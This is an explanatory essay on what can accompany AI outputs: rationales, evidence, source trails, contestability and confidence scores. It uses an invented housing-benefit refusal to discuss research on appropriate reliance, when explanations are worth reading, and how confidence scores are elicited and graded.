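# When AI outputs need a rationale: explanations, confidence scores, source trails and the means to challenge an answer

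## What can accompany an AI answer: scores, explanations, evidence and sources

People who receive an AI system's output, such as an answer to a question, a screening decision or a recommended treatment, have to decide what to do with it. They may get only the output, or designers may attach a confidence score (a number or label for how likely the output is to be correct), an explanation, the documents behind it, or a way to dispute it. Several fields study these additions. Explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for making a system's outputs understandable. Researchers in human-computer interaction test what people do with the added information, and lawyers and philosophers ask what an institution owes to someone it has judged by machine. These fields use the same terms with different meanings, and "explanation" causes the most confusion.

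An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A benefits office uses an AI system to process housing support claims. A woman who lives with her son applies, and a caseworker's screen shows only "claim refused, 87% confident".

### What could follow that line

The caseworker can use the score to sort his work, opening the doubtful refusals first. If the scores are well calibrated, answers scored at 87% are right 87% of the time, so about 13 in 100 such refusals are wrong. He can't tell from the score whether this refusal is one of the 13, or which fact he would need to check to find out.

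Suppose the office adds, "We refused this claim because it does not meet the conditions for support." Anyone who had read "claim refused" already knew this. Text that has the form of an explanation but adds nothing to the answer is a restatement (researchers who study its effects call it a placebic explanation).

A rationale consists of reasons that a reader can test against facts, rules or sources. An example is "Household income is 1,620 euros a month, and the limit for two people is 1,500 euros." A caseworker can look up the limit, the income and the size of the household. Even if the statement turned out to be false, it would still be a rationale, because the caseworker could check it.

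Evidence means the documents, data or calculations that bear on whether the answer is true. Here it is the woman's March payslip, for 1,620 euros. From the payslip alone, the caseworker could only guess whether the problem is that the income is too high or that the employer is in the wrong district. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021), which sorts the explanations that people write for language datasets, likewise says that a passage picked out as evidence does not show how it leads to the answer.

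A source trail is a record that links each claim in an output to the passage, data or step it is based on. For this refusal, it would link the 1,500-euro limit to a paragraph of the housing regulations, the household size to a question on the claim form, and the 1,620 euros to the total on the payslip. The caseworker follows the last link and sees 200 euros of back pay just above the total. The regulations exclude one-off payments from monthly income, so the woman's income is 1,420 euros, which is under the limit, and the refusal is wrong. He might have found the error from the payslip alone, but the link showed him where on it to look.

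The claimant still needs someone to act on the discovery. With an appeal route, she would know where to send proof of the back pay, by what date, and who will look at the claim again. Contestability means that people can dispute a system's output and have it reconsidered. Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) say that a person contests to change a past decision and seeks recourse to change a future one. Advice to earn 120 euros less and apply again would count as recourse, but it would be absurd here because the woman was entitled to the support all along.

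Writers disagree about how much contestability should cover. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as having information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, but need not settle whether the decision was wrong. Alfrink and colleagues apply the term to systems that stay open to human intervention throughout their lifecycle, including design and development. Under the narrow definition, the payslip line would be enough, but in practice the person also needs an office that has to reply.

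### Three questions in one word

A claimant who asks "why?" may want to know why the refusal is correct, what caused the system to give it, or what would change it.

Reasons why an answer is correct concern the claim and the rules, and need not refer to the system. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" in this sense. They treat the supporting details a chatbot adds to an answer as an account of why the answer is correct, without assuming that the model reached it that way. Muralidharan and Savulescu call an algorithm's ability to provide this kind of understanding "justifiability", and argue that it serves fairness and contestability better than openness about the algorithm's inner workings. But Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, reserve "explanation"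 for how a decision came about, and use "justification" for reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the person who receives it.

What caused the output is a question about the machine. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate it with a model that estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. A common method called SHAP splits a single output f(x) into a base value, which is the model's expected output across the dataset, plus a contribution from each feature of the applicant:

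f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

In the example, a loan applicant earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has defaulted twice recently. The base score is 0.4. Income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the job subtracts 0.1, for a total of 0.8. The bank refuses the loan because this is above its threshold. The breakdown doesn't show whether the defaults should have added 0.3.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led the system to its output. Many methods give only an approximate explanation. LIME, for example, makes small changes to the input, records how the model responds, and fits a simple formula to those responses. The formula describes the model's behaviour for inputs close to the original, but may not hold for others.

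A user who asks what would change the output needs a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the output would differ if some of the input were different. A typical example is "With 100 euros more income a month, you would get this loan." Software typically searches for the smallest change that flips the result. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) describes a bank of more than 50 user questions, built from interviews with 20 designers, in which "Why", "Why Not" and "How to be That" are separate categories. Other categories cover the training data and the system's general performance, so users want to know about more than the single output.

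Why a decision is correct, what caused it and what would change it are three questions that can have unrelated answers. Suppose the benefits model learned from past decisions and relies heavily on the claimant's postcode, while a second program writes the sentence about income afterwards. The refusal is incorrect once the caseworker excludes the back pay. The postcode was its main cause, and a new address might change it.

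Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that for a single isolated decision, it matters less whether an explanation like the sentence about income is faithful than whether the reader can use it to verify the answer. They point out that people often reach an answer quickly and work out the justification later, and that this justification can still be good enough to check. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that the person who receives an AI explanation wants to understand the decision process rather than be persuaded that the decision is correct, so making explanations more convincing is an ethical issue in itself.

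Both seem right, but for different people. The caseworker can do his job with a checkable claim about income, wherever it came from. The claimant may suspect that her postcode counted against her, and an unfaithful explanation would hide that even if it were easy to check.

### The person who uses the output and the person it is about

Among the groups that ask for explanations, Liao and Varshney list decision-makers, who use the system directly and need to judge how far to trust it, and people whose lives the output could affect, who need to seek recourse or contest it. Needs also change over time within one role. A doctor with a risk-assessment tool wants an overview of the system while learning to use it, and the reasoning about a particular patient when treating that patient.

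In the benefits office, the caseworker has hundreds of claims, access to the files and a working knowledge of the regulations. He needs a quick way to see which claims deserve a second look. The claimant, who has only one claim, knows about the back pay and he doesn't, but she has probably never seen the regulations.

Tajouri and colleagues explain one refused loan in different ways to show how much readers' needs differ. The applicant's version cites a missed card payment and an income below the required threshold. The auditor's version refers to the regulatory minimum for the risk score, and the developer's gives feature contributions and error rates by age group. They add that the applicant may still not be persuaded, since she may not know who set the threshold or why.

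*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people need the rationale for a decision to contest it, and that transparency about the system is not enough. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that low income led to her refusal. She can object that the income data are wrong or incomplete without knowing how the model came to use income. If she doesn't know which data mattered, she has to vet everything the lender holds on her.

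Huang and Grote observe that someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as sound and wants guidance. Someone contesting it believes there is an error, has to find it herself, and may face an institution with reasons to hide it. If the caseworker makes the final decision, the claimant has to learn both what the system's output was and how he used it, since he could have misused a good recommendation or made up for a bad one.

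A person asking a chatbot usually both reads the answer and lives with the consequences. Someone who asks whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, one of the questions Kim and colleagues gave their participants, has no caseworker as an intermediary and no office to appeal to. They can read the explanation, open the sources and ask again. Kim and colleagues treat the answer, the explanation and the clickable sources as distinct parts of the reply.

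### Appropriate reliance and what people mistake for it

Researchers usually judge whether any of these additions helps by measuring appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output. The concern is older than current AI. Lee and See (2004) asked in *Trust in automation* why people fail to rely on automation appropriately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) has a separate name for each of the four possible outcomes.

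| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Underreliance (detrimental override) |
| System is wrong | Overreliance (detrimental adherence) | Appropriate reliance (corrective override) |

A caseworker who confirms the woman's refusal belongs in the bottom left cell, and one who notices the back pay and overturns the refusal belongs in the bottom right.

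Agreement with the system is easy to count, but the count includes both the right and the wrong outputs that a person accepts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the arithmetic for a system that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. With 300 claims that each have two possible answers, the system is right on 200, and the caseworker accepts 200 of its outputs. If he accepts exactly the right ones and corrects the rest, all 300 decisions are correct. If he instead rejects 100 of the right ones, he accepts the other 100 along with all 100 wrong ones, so only a third of his decisions are correct, even though the agreement rate is the same.

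There is a subtler problem, which affects the table too. A caseworker who accepts a correct refusal may have relied on the system, or he may have reached the same view himself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice, then let them revise. They compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person started out wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
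- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

If a caseworker starts out wrong on 20 claims where the system is right and switches on 15 of them, the caseworker's relative AI reliance is 0.75. The measure excludes cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because an observer cannot tell reliance from coincidence there, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. Researchers have not settled on this method. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found ten that used the simpler scheme in the table, ten that used Schemmer's, and two that measured how much the AI's influence helped or harmed the person's decision.

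Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on advice. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice. Papers often blur this distinction. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) points to two experiments that both set out to measure trust, but one counted how often people followed the machine and the other used a questionnaire.

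Satisfaction is even less closely related to the behaviour in the table. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. Its questionnaire asks whether the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail and seems complete. The claimant could give the sentence about her income the highest rating on all three without learning that the office had counted her back pay.

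Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by its outcome. Two loan applications can be identical on paper and get the same forecast, and then one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the definition above, accepting the forecast was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. They would instead judge reliance by whether the person deferred to whichever party was expected to perform better. Someone who is right 60% of the time does well to defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the system errs.

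They also show that near-perfect reliance on an AI doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In their example, Avery can classify images with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Both get help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers they can check perfectly. Both accept its answer exactly when it is right and otherwise work alone, so Avery reaches 82% accuracy and Blake 55%.

The objection about luck is strongest for forecasts. It is weaker in the housing claim, where the regulations and the payslip had already determined the right answer and the caseworker could have found it. Personal and moral advice is a harder problem because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* acknowledges, there may be no single correct answer. In that case, nobody can say which row of the table the advice belongs in.

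## When a user needs a reason, and how much of one

A caseworker with hundreds of claims can't follow every link to every payslip, so he has to choose which reasons to read. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reviews some 40 years of research on explanation. One of its principles is that the need for explanation is "triggered", meaning that people look for an explanation when something surprises them. Many systems supply one every time anyway. The review cites a study of a simulated diagnosis system in which explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing.

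Besides surprise, a need for reasons can come from high stakes, low confidence or a dispute. Each calls for a different kind of reason.

### Four triggers

When a mistake would have serious consequences, it makes sense to check even an answer that is probably right. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the company's guidebook for designers of AI products, compares two car journeys. A daily commuter may not need a navigation app to explain its arrival time, but someone driving to the airport may need to cross-check it. The guidebook suggests telling the airport driver that traffic data refreshes only once an hour, so they can leave earlier or check another source.

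A high-stakes answer needs a reason that gives details the user can check and states any known gaps. The guidebook describes a running app that suggests a route to someone recovering from an injury. Telling the runner that the app has adjusted the route to aid recovery does little more than restate the recommendation. The guidebook recommends saying instead that the route has little elevation, an even surface and a slow pace, which the runner can compare with a doctor's advice.

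Not everyone can use such details. For *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 people without technical training about four imagined AI systems, which priced houses, predicted diabetes, drove a car and identified birds. One participant said they were unlikely to accept a prediction of an 80% risk of diabetes without reasons they could check. Another felt unable to judge a medical analysis even with the reasons, and wanted only to know how accurate the system was.

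In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) argue that a user who asks "why?" after an unexpected output usually means "why not what I expected?" In their example, a household robot leaves a birthday cake on the patio and its owner asks why. Answering that the cake has to stay cool doesn't help, because the owner already knew that and expected to find it in the fridge. A useful answer supplies what the owner doesn't know, perhaps that the cake is too big for the fridge or that the patio is colder than the house. If the owner knows both facts and still thinks a cake shouldn't be left on a patio, more facts won't help, and the owner needs a way to change the robot's rule.

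Behaviour can be correct and still surprise us. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an optimal chess move would confuse us if a toddler made it, because we don't expect it from a toddler.

Most people Jin and colleagues interviewed wanted an explanation when the system disagreed with them. Many asked for a list of key factors to compare with their own thinking, and some wanted to see the input to check whether it lacked something they knew. Others lost trust and would have stopped reading or asked a human expert. Participants were less interested in reasons when the system agreed with them, and one would not have wasted time on an explanation. Those who still wanted reasons often had another use for them, such as defending a house price to a buyer.

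A simple calculation supports this habit. Suppose the benefits system is right on 90% of claims, the caseworker, working alone, is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 claims with two possible answers, they agree on 660, and the system is wrong on 30 of those, or about 5%. They disagree on 340, and the system is wrong on 70 of those, or about 21%. The system is therefore more than four times as likely to be wrong when they disagree. But 30 of its 100 errors are on claims where the caseworker made the same mistake, so they will never surprise him. If the system learned from past decisions by people like him, he and the system will probably share more errors.

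How much explanation people want also seems to depend on whether a system delivers more or less than they expected. TUN's *When Do We Want AI to Explain Itself?* reports on a 2026 experiment in which 227 single adults used a fictitious dating site that promised five "Top Picks". People who got five trusted the site and felt little need to know how it worked. A brief explanation was enough to raise trust among those who got ten, while those who got only two wanted a detailed one. The matching algorithm was fake, so the experiment could measure how much explanation people wanted but not whether it helped them judge their matches.

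A low confidence score shows that an answer may be wrong but not why, so a useful reason identifies the source of the doubt, such as missing data, conflicting sources or a close alternative. In an example from Google PAIR's guidebook, a running app warns an evening runner that its recommendations don't include street light data. A general warning like "Be careful on your evening run" would give the runner nothing to act on. The guidebook also suggests listing the best alternatives, and one participant in the *EUCA* interviews asked for these when the system was unsure how to identify a bird.

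*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of uncertainty with 208 people. Participants saw a claim, an AI system's verdict on it, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents that they could open. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also read why the system was uncertain, for instance because the two documents conflicted. Another read why it had reached its verdict, and a control group read a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether certainty was high or low. They also found the explanations helpful, particularly when the system was right or highly confident. An explanation of uncertainty seems to work best when it directs readers to the evidence, since they still have to judge the claim themselves.

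A person disputing a decision needs a reason to argue against. When Jin and colleagues asked about an insurer that used the diabetes prediction to set premiums, one participant wanted to know the basis for the prediction so they could discredit it. Such a challenge requires a faithful explanation that the institution will stand by, which Sreedharan and colleagues call soundness. If a lender refuses a loan for lack of collateral and the applicant then produces collateral, the lender should reverse the refusal.

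Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds that people can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning. A claimant who objects to how the office weighed her circumstances needs to know how it weighed them, as well as the figures. She needs this however confident the system is, and even if the decision turns out to be right.

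### When reading a reason is worth the time

The triggers can point in different directions, as when a system is unsure about something trivial. A simple rule shows how they combine. It is the author's illustration, with invented numbers, and not a finding from the literature. Reading a rationale pays when

p × d × L > c

- p is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- d is the chance that reading reveals the error, if there is one.
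- L is the loss that the reader avoids by catching the error.
- c is the cost of reading, in the same unit as L.

Here are two cases in euros, where most of the cost of reading is time.

| | Film recommendation | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chance that reading reveals it (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss avoided (L) | 5 | 20,000 |
| Expected gain (p × d × L) | 0.5 | 200 |
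| Cost of reading (c) | 1 | 5 |
| Worth reading? | No | Yes |

The film recommendation is ten times as likely to be wrong, but only the reason for the dose is worth reading. With well-calibrated scores, the film would appear at 80% confidence and the dose at 98%, so low confidence is neither sufficient nor necessary for a reason to be worth reading. The reason for the film would become worth reading only if confidence fell below 60%, while the reason for the dose would remain worth reading until confidence rose above 99.95%. If the model is overconfident, p is higher than the score suggests, which strengthens the case for reading.

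A restatement can't reveal an error, so d is zero and the expected gain is zero, however dangerous the drug. The nurse who reads it loses 5 euros' worth of time.

d also depends on the reader. For the line about household income, d is higher for the claimant than for the caseworker, because the claimant knows about her back pay. Disputes are therefore a good source of corrections.

The rule so far leaves out a cost. A reader can also reject an answer that was right, perhaps because the rationale was confusing or mentioned an unfamiliar factor. Let f be the chance that reading causes someone to reject a right answer, and R the loss when that happens. Reading then pays when

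p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × R > c

Suppose 20 of 1,000 drug doses are wrong, and a nurse who reads the rationales catches 10 of the errors, saving 200,000 euros. If she also rejects 10% of the 980 correct doses, and each rejection costs 2,000 euros in delays and extra tests, the false alarms cost 196,000 euros. The remaining gain of 4,000 euros is less than the 5,000 euros it costs to have her read the rationales. If she rejected only 1% of the correct doses, the false alarms would cost 19,600 euros and reading would be well worth it. When errors are rare, nearly every answer she reads about is correct, so even a modest tendency to reject correct answers can cancel the benefit.

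### Whether a reliable system needs to give reasons

For many everyday tools, an explanation isn't worth reading. Google PAIR gives the example of a phone camera that adjusts to the light, where explaining each adjustment would distract the photographer. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a broader view that explanations are largely unnecessary, because systems like Facebook's make millions of recommendations and no users ask why.

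They reject that view, and one of their counterexamples also comes from Facebook. After some users watched a video of an African man in an everyday situation, the site reportedly asked whether they would like to see more videos of primates. One bad recommendation may do one user very little harm, but the fault behind it can affect many people. The message at least made this fault visible. Users would have had much more trouble noticing it if the system had silently added primate videos to their feeds.

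Medicine is the harder case, because L is large and some philosophers still hold that tested reliability is enough. Buijsman sets out their argument to answer it. Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors have often used effective treatments without a theory of why they worked, and that people aren't especially good at explaining their own decisions either. On this view, it would be odd to hold AI to a higher standard, and a hospital that chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain would leave some patients undiagnosed and give others unnecessary tests.

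Durán and Jongsma similarly argued in 2021 that a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because a reliable system produced it. To count as reliable, a system must test well and its outputs must be sensible indicators for the decision, so a program that rated criminality from photographs of faces would fail even with high test scores. Krishnan (2020) argued that auditors can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, without an explanation of any single outcome.

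Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the AI was 86% accurate, but participants kept their own first answer in 72% of disagreements. People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They spent less time on the task and clicked less, apparently because the better system made them less attentive.

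In a study by Spatola (2024), participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it just as much after its accuracy dropped.

These studies show that reliability isn't enough, but not that current explanations provide what is missing. Buijsman acknowledges that common methods, such as scores for each input feature, have brought little or no improvement in user studies. He is more hopeful about explanations designed for a particular task to make the output easier to check, which reduced overreliance in a few experiments. He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results once human errors are counted, its results give no reason to replace it with a less accurate but explainable one. It is also unclear how often anyone has to make that choice,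 since several studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

Other replies don't depend on results. Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanations on informed self-advocacy, meaning people should be able to present their interests, find their way through systems of rules and hold someone to account for mistakes. On this view, a person should be able to do these things even if every decision about them is correct.

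The reliability argument is strongest when d in the rule is close to zero for everyone who might read the explanation. If neither the patient nor the doctor could spot an error in the system's reasons, a good record of testing is the best available support. The argument is much weaker when someone could catch the error in a minute, as with the housing claim.

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems but changing their role, so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. He describes a sepsis system that suggests which tests to run next and leaves the diagnosis to the clinician, who can justify it by the test results. In another example, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses the rest without AI, so anyone whose claim is refused can get a human's reasons. A benefits office could do the same by letting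 the system approve claims but never refuse them. This looks like a good solution for institutions that can divide the work between AI and staff, but it does much less for someone who asks a chatbot a question directly.

### How much to show

An explanation can be too long even when the user has good reason to ask for one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" needs only two parts, that the agent had a card and that it prefers to use its own. Winikoff calls the shorter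 answer contrastive because it covers only the difference between what the agent did and a particular alternative.

He then showed people three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed the answers of 104 participants. One group read full explanations, one read contrastive ones and one read none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot and the drone was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones, and 3.33 and 3.5 with none. The group without explanations did not differ significantly in trust from either of the others. But in two of the six scenarios, its members were more confident than the readers of full explanations that the system had done the right thing.

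Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so this loss of confidence was a drawback, like the false alarms in the drug example. But the participants only gave ratings and had no answers to accept or reject. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex, but they also differed from the contrastive ones in content, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

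Short explanations may address the wrong question. In one pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation gave the robot's reason for using a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suggests letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

More explanation can also increase trust. Microsoft's design guideline *Make clear why the system did what it did* recommends making explanations available but using them judiciously, because merely having one can increase trust and lead to overreliance. Mueller and colleagues warn that people may rely on a system simply because they have received more information about it, whether or not they understand it any better. The effect of length on trust thus seems to vary, but a longer explanation is better only if the added text helps the reader tell right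 answers from wrong ones.

Designers can avoid fixing one length for everybody by disclosing the reasons in layers. Google PAIR recommends partial explanations, which leave out what is unknown, too complex or not useful, with further detail for those who want it. Participants in the *EUCA* interviews came up with similar designs. One wanted to start with a decision tree of two features and click on a branch to see more, and another wanted to hide features that contributed little. For the housing claim, the layers might be:

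1. **The reason in one line.** This gives the household's income and the limit, both in euros.
2. **The sources.** Links lead from each figure to the payslip, the claim form or the regulations.
3. **The doubtful points.** The system counted the whole payslip total as monthly income and did not check for one-off payments.
4. **The full record.** This holds all the inputs, the version of the system and of the rules, the score, and the name of the person who confirmed the refusal.

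The claimant may need only the first line to see that the income is wrong. The caseworker can confirm the error from the second layer, and an auditor who suspects that it has affected other people would want the fourth layer. For some decisions, such as those involving software that governments use in criminal sentencing, Google PAIR suggests an explanation complete enough for a third party to replicate the result.

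Layers work only if the top one gives people a reason to open the next. If the first line had been "income too high", the claimant would have had no figure to object to. A good first line can also discourage people from reading further. In a study by Warren and colleagues, participants used the evidence documents less when they were given a written explanation, although they did turn to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. That saves time when the explanation is sound, but people may miss a convincing error in the first layer. It would be safer to put the third layer's warning about one-off payments next to the income figure, since this refusal is most likely to be wrong there.

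### Choosing the moment to explain

The simplest way to time an explanation is to wait until the user asks for one. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) notes that people tend to accept an explanation when a system offers it because they see no downside, so acceptance is weak evidence of need. The paper looked for signs of need that software could record during use. From an online study with 66 participants, it identified 17 possible signs in users' behaviour within a system and eight based on system events. Going back and forth between pages, for example, may suggest that someone is confused. A further experiment would be needed to show that explanations triggered by these candidate signals improve decisions.

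Spillner and colleagues propose a robot that would keep a record of its interactions with its owner and use it to estimate which of its facts and rules the owner already shares. If the owner has put large cakes on the patio before, the robot can skip that part of the explanation and mention only today's temperature. Sreedharan and colleagues expect people to need fewer explanations over time because they learn what to expect from a system and come to trust it.

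That is convenient but risky. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also asked less of a system that was usually right, and they made worse decisions. A program that detects confusion would miss this, because a person who calmly accepts a wrong answer shows no sign of needing help. The system therefore has to give some explanations based on the stakes and its own uncertainty, regardless of how the user behaves. The benefits office could include the one-line reason and its links with every refusal and leave them out of approvals.

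Disputes are the hardest to time because the claimant may not learn about the income limit until months after the refusal. By then, the regulations may have changed and the office may have replaced the model. To give her the actual grounds, the office has to save the full record of every refusal on the day of the decision, including the many that nobody questions.

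## What a confidence score tells a user and what it leaves out

The saved record of the housing refusal includes the 87% confidence score that the caseworker saw. Whether this means the refusal has an 87% chance of being right depends on how the system produced the score and how accurate its earlier scores proved.

### Where scores come from

An ordinary classifier calculates a score as part of making its prediction, but that score isn't necessarily the probability that the prediction is right. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments with AI advice, including one about loans. The loan system's confidence score, from 0 to 100, was a rescaled measure of the model's uncertainty between its options. Scores counted as "high" from 61.6, where the top quarter of scores began. A score of 62 therefore did not mean that the system would be right 62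 times in 100.

Language models write text in small pieces called tokens and calculate a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities of the letters A to D just before the model answers. Suppose they are 0.60, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to tokens that aren't answers. Dividing 0.60 by the total for the four letters, 0.80, gives A a confidence of 75%. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured confidence in short written answers by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and taking the probability of "true".

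Companies often don't give outsiders the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these probabilities also become misleading when the model writes out its reasoning first. If the reasoning ends by naming answer C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, so its probability will be high however weak the reasoning was.

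Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine runs out of ten end in "refuse", the score is 90%. This needs no access to the model's internals, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. It also misses any error that recurs. A system that treats the woman's back pay as regular income in every run would refuse her claim all ten times and score 100%.

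The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by ending each question with a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. This works with any model, but the score is itself generated text, and it may reflect the wording of the request as much as the chance that the answer is right.

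*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines the gap between stated confidence and accuracy inside small open models from three families. In one model, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes while reading a question predicted fairly well how often it would answer correctly (the correlation was 0.80). But the internal pattern linked to a high stated score was almost unrelated to the pattern linked to being right. The stated score therefore reflected little of the usable information inside the model about its own chance of error. The mismatch was worse when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply.

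A model's confidence score also seems to depend on whose answer it is scoring. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. It also reports that presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a score reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

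### Grading a score

Researchers grade scores by comparing them with what turned out to be right. Write pᵢ for the score on answer i, as a number between 0 and 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference over n answers:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81 to the sum, a wrong answer at 60% adds 0.36, and a right answer at 90% adds only 0.01. The squares make honesty the best policy. If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected penalty for stating p is

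q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the stated number, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A system therefore gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by their score, for example 70–80%, 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin k, which holds nₖ answers, she compares the average score with the share of right answers, and then averages the gaps:

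ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

If a system's answers in the top bin average 95% confidence and 85% of them are right, the gap in that bin is 0.10. Expected calibration error (ECE) depends somewhat on the bin boundaries, which is one reason ffrench-Constant and colleagues preferred the Brier score. ECE also doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so many papers report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

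### A hundred answers at 80%

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, scores every answer at 80%, and gets 80 right. All the answers fall in one bin, where the average score and the share of right answers are both 0.8, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero and the scores are perfectly calibrated. But because the scores are all the same, they don't show which 20 answers are wrong. A user with time to check only 50 answers can't use the scores to choose which ones, and checking 50 at random will find ten errors on average.

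Suppose another system also gets 80 of 100 answers right, but scores 50 of the answers at 96% and the other 50 at 64%. If 48 of the first group and 32 of the second are right, this system is perfectly calibrated too, and a reader who checks the 50 answers scored 64% will find 18 of the 20 errors.

| | Every answer at 80% | Half at 96%, half at 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
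| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.134 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Errors found by checking the 50 lowest scores | 10 on average | 18 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer outscores every wrong one. The second column is plausible, since the token probabilities of GPT-3.5 had an AUC of 0.751 in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

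Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about constant scores in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Results from *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 difficult proof challenges in theoretical computer science, come close to a real example. At one of its settings, Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of only 1.7%, but an automatic checker accepted just 2.0% of its proofs. A model could achieve that calibration error by giving every proof a score of about 2%, which wouldn't help a user find the eight or so proofs that the checker accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, had a calibration error of 10.8%, but the checker accepted 18.1% of its proofs, so it would be the better system for most purposes.

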